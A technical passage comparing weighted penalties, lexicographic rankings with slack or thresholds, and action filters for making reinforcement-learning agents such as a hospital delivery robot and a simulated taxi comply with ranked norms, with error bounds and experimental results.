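This calculation requires knowing D and δ. A learning agent can bound D. With γ = 0.99 and at most one violation of the lower norm per step, for example, D can't exceed 100. But δ depends on the probabilities in the MDP, which the agent doesn't know before it learns. Skalse and colleagues face a similar problem, because their proof that lexicographic learning finds the right policy requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, a limit they admit "can in general not be determined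 a priori".

Chance also makes δ very small. Suppose the robot has a 0.10% chance of touching someone in one corridor and a 0.11% chance in another. Then δ is at most 0.0001, and with D = 100 the higher weight must be more than a million times the lower one. If a difference between two policies matters only after three events in a row, each with a 1% probability, δ falls to 0.000001 and the ratio rises to 100 million.

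These ratios multiply from one norm to the next. With four norms, each weighted a million times as heavily as the one below, the top weight is 10¹⁸ times the lowest. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so when the agent adds the weights for a touch and a noise, the noise's weight is lost to rounding.

The hospital can also use the ratio to test whether it really wants absolute priority. A ratio of a million means that raising the chance of contact by 1 in 10,000 is worse than blocking the exit for a hundred steps. If the staff find that absurd, they want H to have a large weight but not absolute priority.

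When violations can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula, including a weighted sum, can turn a strict ranking of two norms into one number. Each value on the higher norm would need its own separate stretch of the number line, to leave room for the lower norm, and the higher norm has more values than the line has separate stretches.

### A planner that writes the ranking into one number

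Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the violations. Their planner uses signal temporal logic, which resembles linear temporal logic but also measures how far a car is from satisfying or violating a rule. It works in four steps:

1. It simulates a possible path and measures how badly the path violates each rule. The measure combines the size of a violation with its duration, since size alone can't distinguish a car that returns to its lane from one that doesn't.
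2. It sorts each violation into one of a limited number of levels, with 0 for compliance. Driving 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h above the speed limit can then count as the same.
3. It writes the levels as binary numbers and joins them together, with the most important rule on the left. The result is a single score.
4. It repeats this for many random variations of the path, gradually concentrates on those with low scores, and returns the best one.

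For the broken-down vehicle, the researchers use one level of violation for collisions, six for lack of progress and three for leaving the lane. These need one, three and two binary digits respectively.

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Overtakes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
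| Stays in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The score is a weighted sum in which one level of collision adds 32, while the most the other rules can add together is 6 × 4 + 3 = 27. The levels are whole numbers, so δ is 1, and D is the highest level of each rule. The designer therefore knows δ and D in advance, which a learner does not.

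In their main tests, Halder and colleagues ranked 12 rules. The limits of the car came first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Staying in lane, giving way at junctions and the speed limit ranked lower, and comfort and punctuality came last. The first two rules had one level of violation each and the other ten had 31 each, so a score has 52 binary digits and the top rule has a weight of 2⁵¹, more than two quadrillion.

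The planner was first tested on a simulated left turn at a busy junction. The car broke the lower-ranked rule about staying in lane to move aside for an ambulance, then returned to its lane. When an impatient driver cut in, the car braked hard and followed that driver across.

They then ran 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic simulations, and compared the single score with the usual method of optimising one rule after another. The single score took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 for the usual method. The usual method also failed to find a path in 51.3% of the scenarios, because each rule it had optimised became a constraint on the next search. Where it succeeded, the two methods found almost equally good paths. The single score is faster because it replaces 12 searches with one, so the speedup should carry over to other sampling-based planners.

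When rounding puts two paths in the same level on a higher rule, a lower rule decides between them, even if one path was better on the higher rule. In 10,000 small test problems, this error shrank as the researchers added levels. Small differences still matter at the boundaries between levels, where rounding can put two nearly identical violations in different levels.

The method also relies on certainty. The planner scores each path as if other vehicles were certain to keep their present speed. If it averaged over several possible futures, the levels would no longer be whole numbers. If two neighbouring rules have 31 levels each, the higher one has 32 times the weight of the lower. A 10% chance of a level 1 violation of the higher rule would then carry a penalty of 3.2, and a certain level 4 violation of the lower rule would carry a penalty of 4. The planner would choose the path that risks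 violating the higher rule, which a strict ranking forbids. A hospital robot that learns from chance encounters therefore can't copy these weights. To follow a strict ranking, it has to learn a separate Q-value for each norm and compare them one norm at a time.

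## Does the choice stay stable while the agent is still learning?

The Q-values a robot compares are seldom exact, and they change with every trip while it is learning. A nurse who has seen the robot wait at the junction wants to know whether it will still wait there after another night of training.

We can put each response to deadlocks through four tests:

1. Convergence: if the agent trains for long enough, do its values settle, and do they lead to the right choice?
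2. Error: if the learned values are slightly wrong, is the resulting loss small too?
3. Task reward: does the choice in a deadlock stay the same when the designer changes the rewards for the agent's job?
4. Amendment: when somebody changes a norm, does the agent have to train again?

Weights and rankings differ most on the error test.

### Small errors with weights

Let C(a) be the true weighted cost of action a, and let Ĉ(a) be the cost that the robot has learned. Suppose each learned cost is at most e away from the true one. The best action is a*, but the robot takes â, the action with the lowest learned cost. Then:

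- C(â) ≤ Ĉ(â) + e, because the learned cost of â is at most e too low;
- Ĉ(â) ≤ Ĉ(a*), because the robot preferred â;
- Ĉ(a*) ≤ C(a*) + e, because the learned cost of a* is at most e too high.

Together these give C(â) ≤ C(a*) + 2e, so the mistake costs at most 2e.

At the hospital junction, crossing has a weighted cost of 4 and waiting has a cost of 6. With e = 0.5, the robot can't rank them in the wrong order, because it learns at most 4.5 for crossing and at least 5.5 for waiting. With e = 1.2, it might learn 5.2 for crossing and 4.8 for waiting. It would then wait, although the true cost of waiting is 2 higher, which is within the limit of 2.4.

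The limit applies to a single choice. If the robot can make a similar mistake at every step, the losses add up to at most 2e / (1 − γ), which follows from a result by Skalse and colleagues. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2. The limit also grows if the robot learns a separate count for each norm and then multiplies the counts by the weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, because an error of e in every count can make the total wrong by 16e.

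The robot can keep changing its choice even when the possible loss is small. Suppose B, the norm against blocking the fire exit, has a weight of 1.35. Waiting then has a penalty of 4.05 and crossing has a penalty of 4, so an error of 0.03 in each value can make the robot wait one day and cross the next. The difference hardly matters by the hospital's weights, but the nurses can't plan around behaviour that keeps changing. The designer can have the robot keep its earlier choice until another action looks better by more than 2e. This prevents the robot from switching back and forth, because a learned difference of more than 2e means that the new action is better. However, the robot's choice can now be worse than the best action by up to 4e, instead of 2e.

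### Small errors with a strict ranking

Suppose the hospital ranks its norms H > P > B > N. Neither crossing nor waiting touches anyone, so both have a true value of 0 on H. The robot has learned 0 for crossing but −0.01 for waiting, so it rules out waiting when it compares the two on H. It then crosses, which violates P. An error of 0.000001 would have the same effect.

The loss on H is still at most 2e, for the same reason as with weights, but the loss on P can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst action on that norm. If crossing meant a thousand steps in the ward, the robot would accept a thousand violations of P to avoid a nonexistent 1% chance of contact.

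The problem arises when actions tie, which tends to happen often in deadlocks. At the junction, only one of the three actions violates any given norm, so the other two always tie on that norm.

Two actions can stay exactly tied in a table of Q-values if every entry starts at 0 and no touch ever follows either action, because every update then averages zeros. But if somebody stumbles against the robot once while it is waiting, the value of waiting on H drops from 0 to −0.05, given a learning rate of 0.05. Each later wait without an accident brings that value 5% closer to 0, so it is about −0.01 after 32 of them, but it never gets back to exactly 0. The robot will therefore cross from then on, unless somebody stumbles against it in the ward as well, so which norm it breaks can depend on the most recent accident.

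The norm-guided agent, which counts non-compliant steps, has the same weakness. Reversing and crossing each take one such step, so both have a norm value of −1. If the agent learns −1.01 for reversing, it crosses and commits two violations instead of one. An agent that counts every violation is safer here, because the true values are −1 and −2 and errors below 0.5 can't reverse their order.

None of this matters when the learned values are accurate and one policy is clearly best. Neufeld trained agents on the miniature Pac-Man game with a weighted sum and with a ranking, and both methods produced the same policy.

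### What slack repairs and what it costs

Slack is a tolerance within which the agent treats two learned values as equal. With a slack of 0.05 on H, the robot still considers waiting an option, because its value of −0.01 is less than 0.05 below the best value. The robot then compares the two actions on P, rejects crossing and waits.

If every learned value is within e of the true one, two equally good actions can appear up to 2e apart, so the slack must be at least 2e to treat them as equal. An action that is truly worse by d can appear worse by only d − 2e, so the slack must be smaller than that for the robot to detect the difference. Both conditions can hold only if d is greater than 4e. With e = 0.01, the robot can distinguish certain contact from no contact using any slack between 0.02 and 0.98. But if the designer also wants it to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the risk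 of contact, no slack is suitable, and the robot needs more accurate values.

Slack moves the sudden change in behaviour from a difference of 0 to a difference of 0.05, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the true chance of contact is 0.05 higher for waiting than for crossing. The robot then waits if it has learned a difference of 0.049 and crosses if it has learned 0.051. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might switch back and forth for ever in such a case, though they think it unlikely. It should happen less often than with a strict ranking, because deadlocks often produce exact ties but rarely a difference of exactly 0.05.

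The slack causes a larger problem when the agent uses it repeatedly. Suppose the robot is in a long corridor and can keep to the wall or drive down the middle, which is faster but carries a 5% chance of touching somebody at each step. A Q-value assumes that the agent will choose as well as possible afterwards, so the value of driving down the middle is only 0.05 below the best, which is within the slack. At the next step the robot faces the same comparison and drives down the middle again.

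With slack τ, the total loss on the top norm can reach

τ / (1 − γ).

With a slack of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 5 touches. Over a 1,000-step shift without discounting, it is 50. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss can't exceed this limit once the values have settled, and that the loss reaches it in some MDPs. To keep the total below one touch with γ = 0.99, the hospital would need a slack below 0.01, which only works if the learned values are within 0.005 of the true ones.

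They prove the same limit for the second norm but show that none exists for the third or any later one. Suppose action x is the right choice under the ranking, and action y is slightly worse on H but close enough that the slack allows it. If y is better than x on P, the robot takes it, and nothing limits how badly y does on B. The robot might block the fire exit for an hour. With slack, the hospital's ranking therefore guarantees a limit for touching people and entering the ward, but not for blocking fire exits or making noise.

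### When the values settle

Skalse and colleagues prove that their lexicographic algorithm converges to a policy that follows the ranking exactly, under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The rewards, including the penalties, stay within fixed limits.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or the task always ends.
4. The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough for the agent to keep correcting its values, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
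5. The slack is greater than 0 and smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions.

Ordinary Q-learning also needs the first four conditions, so an agent that learns one weighted total converges without the fifth. The fifth sets a limit that a designer can't know beforehand. It also can't hold as printed wherever two actions tie, because the smallest difference is then 0. The paper's appendix discusses tied actions, so the condition presumably means the smallest difference other than 0.

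A designer might try to avoid the problem by shrinking the slack towards 0 during training. This can fail if the slack shrinks faster than the errors do. The agent then treats one of two tied actions as worse while it learns the values of the lower norms, and it may never correct those values. Skalse and colleagues recommend shrinking the slack very slowly, which they expect to work in practice but have not proved.

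The fourth condition requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, so a hospital robot has to keep touching people while it learns. Alcaraz's agents, for example, took a random action at least 10% of the time throughout training. A robot that did this at the junction would reverse in a third of those cases and touch someone about 33 times in 1,000 arrivals, even if its learned policy were perfect. Skalse and colleagues say that their method guarantees a safe policy at the end of learning, but not safety during it. The hospital therefore has to train the robot in a simulation and switch learning off before the robot meets patients. The policy then can't drift, but it also can't correct for anything the simulation got wrong.

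### Fixed thresholds

Instead of a slack, a designer can set a fixed threshold for each norm, a method called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. For each norm in turn, the agent keeps the actions whose values reach the threshold, or the best action if none does. A threshold is an absolute limit, such as one noise per trip, whereas a slack limits how much worse than the best available action the robot may do.

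The method has no general proof of convergence. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the best value now equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that this equation no longer holds once there are thresholds.

The robot can exceed its noise limit because the Q-value covers only future noise. Suppose a trip has three corridors, the robot can save time in each by beeping, and the threshold on N is −1. In the first corridor, beeping once and then staying silent has a value of −1, which meets the threshold, so the robot beeps. In the second, the earlier beep isn't counted, so beeping once more also has a value of −1, and the robot beeps again. The same happens in the third corridor, so the robot makes three noises when the limit is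 one.

Vamplew and colleagues had already found that the method fails when a thresholded objective gives rewards along the way, because the agent ignores the rewards it has already received. Norms almost always have this form, because an agent can violate them at any step. The designer can add the number of noises so far to the state, but the agent then has more states to learn. Neufeld's threshold of 0 also avoids the problem. No norm value can be above 0, so no violation meets the threshold, and the agent follows a strict ranking, which is sensitive to small errors.

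Tercan and Prabhu describe a second kind of failure, which affects obligations to bring something about. In their maze, the agent's main objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. In the hospital version, the robot must deliver a medicine, for a reward of 100, and should keep out of the ward if it can. Suppose the threshold is 100 and γ = 0.9. The last step of the delivery has a value of 100, the one before it 90 and the one before that 81. Until the last step, no action reaches the threshold, so the robot takes the action with the highest value for the delivery. This leads it straight through the ward, even if there is a way round.

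Without discounting, every action has a value of 100, because the robot can always deliver the medicine later. It stays out of the ward but has no incentive to ever reach its destination.

In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li and Czarnecki trained a simulated car using slack instead of a threshold. They warn that the method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections. Slack doesn't solve the delivery problem either, because moving one step away from the goal delays the delivery more than standing still for a step. Any slack that allows the robot to start a detour therefore also allows it to stand still at every step, and standing still keeps it out of the ward.

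Tercan and Prabhu propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning the best values first. It improves the most important objective that hasn't reached its threshold and avoids changes that would make more important ones worse. They tested it with different random seeds, which determine a program's chance events. When the task gave rewards along the way, 7 of 10 seeds led to a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When the task was to reach a goal and avoid certain tiles, only 4 of 10 did. So the algorithm can solve problems where thresholds fail, but whether it does on a given run depends a good deal on chance.

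### A judge for an autonomous taxi

π-NoCCHIO, the system that Alcaraz built, uses slack for a different purpose. It has a component called the judge, which works in these steps after each action:

1. It turns the state that the agent has reached into facts, such as "on the road" or "in the city".
2. For each norm, it collects the stakeholders' arguments that fit these facts.
3. It works out which arguments stand, given which of them attack each other. If two arguments attack each other equally, it follows the stakeholder with the higher priority.
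4. If the norm stands and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge returns −1, and otherwise 0.

When a taxi stops on a city road, the norm against stopping applies, but the taxi company argues for an exception because taxis have to let customers in and out. The police argue against that exception if there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. Then the norm still applies and the taxi gets −1.

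The judge evaluates only what has happened, so the stakeholders' arguments needn't deal with probabilities. Unlike the Jiminy advisor, the judge doesn't recommend actions or settle conflicts between norms. The agent learns to predict the judge's verdicts as one Q-value, QV, and its task reward as another, QR.

In the standard version, it compares actions by QV first and then by QR, as a norm-guided agent does. Alcaraz considers this too strict for some purposes and adds a version with slack, which he calls δ-lexicographic selection. His example has three actions:

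| Action | QV | QR |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

The strict agent takes a. An agent with δ = 0.3 keeps a and c, because both are within 0.3 of the best QV, and then takes c for its higher reward. It applies no slack when comparing rewards.

Alcaraz gives two reasons for the slack δ. It stops the agent from discarding an action over a meaningless difference, such as 0.999 against 0.998, and it lets the agent accept a little risk for a better reward. One number can't serve both purposes well. A slack of 0.01 is enough to absorb small errors, but a slack of 0.3 also lets the taxi run a 20% risk of a violation for 5 points.

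He also suggests setting the slack as a share of the range between the best and worst values. With a share of 10%, the slack in the example is 0.1 and the agent takes a. If there were also an action d with a QV of −10, the slack would rise to 1 and the agent would take b, which is certain to cause a violation. Adding an action the agent should never take would therefore change its choice among the others, which wouldn't happen with a fixed slack.

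Alcaraz compared the strict agent and the agent with slack in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares. Each agent drove a taxi and earned a reward of 100 for picking up a passenger and taking them to a building. The taxi could drive slowly or fast in four directions, and the agent lost points with each step. Three norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger stood on the road and another near a car park. Picking up the second carried a penalty of 5 points but complied with the norms. The agents trained for two million steps in each of the first two versions of the town.

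| Version | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Every step costs points | A reward of 77, where a compliant agent could get 79 |
| Taxi-B | Steps before the pick-up are free, and a pick-up earns points | The maximum reward of 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes cancels the exception to the speed limit | The agent obeys the speed limit when the operator cancels the exception |
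| Taxi-D | One pavement square offers a short cut | The strict agent avoids it, and the agent with slack takes it for a higher reward |

In Taxi-A, the missing 2 points came from a step back that the agent took because its state didn't show exactly when morning would turn into day. In Taxi-B, the agent waited until evening to pick up the passenger, because an exception allowed it to drive fast then. The agent broke no norm, but Alcaraz counts the wait as norm avoidance.

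The two agents differ only in Taxi-D. The slack there was 1, which Alcaraz describes as tolerating one violation. But the agent applies the slack again at every step, so it tolerates one violation per choice. If the town had five such short cuts, the agent could take all five.

The experiments show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts and that slack can increase its reward. They don't show whether slack protects an agent from errors in a deadlock, because a compliant route was always open and the agent used a table of values in a small town.

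### Neural networks

In larger problems, a neural network usually replaces the table. Correcting the network's value for waiting at one junction also shifts its values at similar junctions, whereas correcting a table entry changes only that entry. These shared changes speed up learning but also disturb ties between actions.

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes how combining Q-learning with a neural network can also create feedback loops in which the value estimates get stuck far from the truth or grow without limit. This can happen because a Q-learning agent corrects each estimate using other estimates, and learns about the best policy while following a different one. As standard precautions, Schiehl's agents learned from stored experiences in random order and took their targets from a second network that changed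 more slowly.

His thesis combines norm-guided learning with the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the agents complied with the norms and won most of their games. They couldn't do as well in a more complex version. The complex game may be harder, but a ranking also makes the agent depend on small differences in the norm values, which a network is more likely to get wrong when it has more states to cover.

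Skalse and colleagues tested neural networks in three environments, each with one cost to avoid and one reward to earn, and trained every algorithm ten times in each. When the agent had to balance a pole without leaving a safe area, their value-based network stayed quite safe and earned more than the other safe algorithms. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways at random, the same network was the safest but earned no reward.

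The third environment was a busy road junction. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions much better than an agent that acted at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully, since the agent at least improves on its second objective. That is a doubtful advantage when the first objective is to follow a norm, because a hospital wouldn't want its delivery robot to get faster if it can't learn to avoid people.

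Weighted penalties depend on the learning method too, as the 2026 Pac-Man experiments showed. The limit of 2e still applies with a network, but it is of little use if e is large and unknown.

### When the task reward changes

The filter's least-violation fallback fails the third test because the task reward breaks its ties. A strict ranking of all four norms passes if the task comes last. Weights pass if the agent keeps them separate from the task reward, but a restraining bolt fails because it adds the two together.

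Slack partly undoes the protection that a ranking gives. In Alcaraz's example with δ = 0.3, the agent takes action c because its reward is 15, while the reward for a is 10. If the designer lowers the reward for c to 9, the agent returns to a and no longer risks a violation. The agent chooses by reward within the slack, so a smaller slack limits how much a change in the agent's job can alter its compliance.

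### When a norm changes

People can edit a filter's norms without retraining the agent, but a learned policy usually needs more training when its norms change. Neufeld et al. list this need for retraining among the drawbacks of their first normative restraining bolts.

Learning a separate value for each norm can save some of the work. Suppose the robot has stored only the totals at the junction, 4 for crossing and 6 for waiting, and the hospital lowers the weight of B from 2 to 1. The robot can't calculate the new totals from the old ones. If it has stored the violations of each norm, it can immediately calculate that the total for crossing is still 4 and the total for waiting is now 3, so it waits.

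However, the values the agent learned for the corridors leading to the junction are still based on crossing there. It has to relearn them, although it can start from the old values.

With a ranking, how much the robot has to relearn after a norm is amended depends on that norm's position. The value of each norm depends on the norms above it but not on those below, because the higher norms limit the actions that the agent may take later. If the hospital amends N, the lowest norm, the robot has to relearn only N and its task values, but amending H, the most important norm, means relearning everything.

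In π-NoCCHIO, nobody can change a norm or add one after training, because the agent has never learned what the new norm requires. Alcaraz partly solves this problem with a set of switches, which he tested in Taxi-C. An operator can declare each norm in force, declare it suspended, or leave the decision to the judge. During training, the program sets these switches at random so the agent learns to respond to them.

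During an evacuation, for instance, this lets a hospital suspend the norm against entering the ward, without retraining the robot. An intruder could also use it to suspend norms, so Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive ones without a switch.

### A filter that doesn't learn

The filter does best on convergence because its norms are not learned. If the labels and rules stay the same, it removes the same actions on the first day of training as it does after a year. A wrong label can still suddenly change which actions it removes.

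The exception allows the robot to block the fire exit while it gives way to a person within two metres. If a person is 1.9 metres away, waiting is compliant and the robot waits. If a sensor error of 20 centimetres puts the person at 2.1 metres, and all the other labels stay the same, the exception no longer applies. The junction is then a deadlock again, and the fallback makes the robot reverse and brush against the person.

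Designers of safety systems often assume the worst when a reading is uncertain, but this is difficult in a deadlock because an assumption that protects one norm can make violating another more likely. If the robot treats people as close whenever their distance is uncertain, it blocks the fire exit more often, and if it treats them as distant, it may reverse into them. It is better to smooth the label, for example by ending the exception only after several consecutive readings above two metres.

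The labels may also come from a program that learns. Alcaraz suggests simple formulas where they are enough, but also allows for a classifier or large language model that extracts facts from images or sounds. If the hospital keeps retraining such a classifier, the filter's verdicts can drift even if the norms stay the same.

The policy underneath the filter can also cause problems. Alcaraz points out that an agent trained only on its task reward hasn't learned to predict future violations, so it has no good basis for choosing when the filter leaves it with several forbidden actions. The forced choice can also lead it into unfamiliar states. A robot that almost always reversed during training has seldom seen what happens after it waits, so its Q-values for those states are based on a few random attempts. Training with the filter on gives the robot more experience of these states.

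The verdicts below assume a table of values rather than a neural network. In the first two rows, the norms are in a filter, so an error means a wrong label.

| Response | Does it converge? | Small error, small loss? | Same choice after a change of task reward? | After a norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Nothing to learn about the norms | No, one wrong label can flip the choice | Yes, if only one action is left | Edit the rule |
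| Fewest violations now | Nothing to learn about the norms | No, for the same reason | No, reward breaks ties | Edit the rule |
| Counting non-compliant steps over time | Yes, for the norm values | No, if two actions tie | Yes, unless the norms leave a tie | Train again |
| Weights, separate from the task reward | Yes | Yes, at most 2e per choice | Yes, unless the totals tie | Train again, with less work if each norm has its own value |
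| Weights inside the task reward | Yes | Yes, at most 2e of the combined total | No | Train again |
| Strict ranking | Yes, with a slack below an unknown limit | No, if two actions tie | Yes, if the task comes last and the norms leave no tie | Relearn that norm and everything below it |
| Ranking with a larger slack | No proof | Yes, if real differences exceed 4e and the slack fits between | Only outside the slack | Relearn that norm and everything below it |
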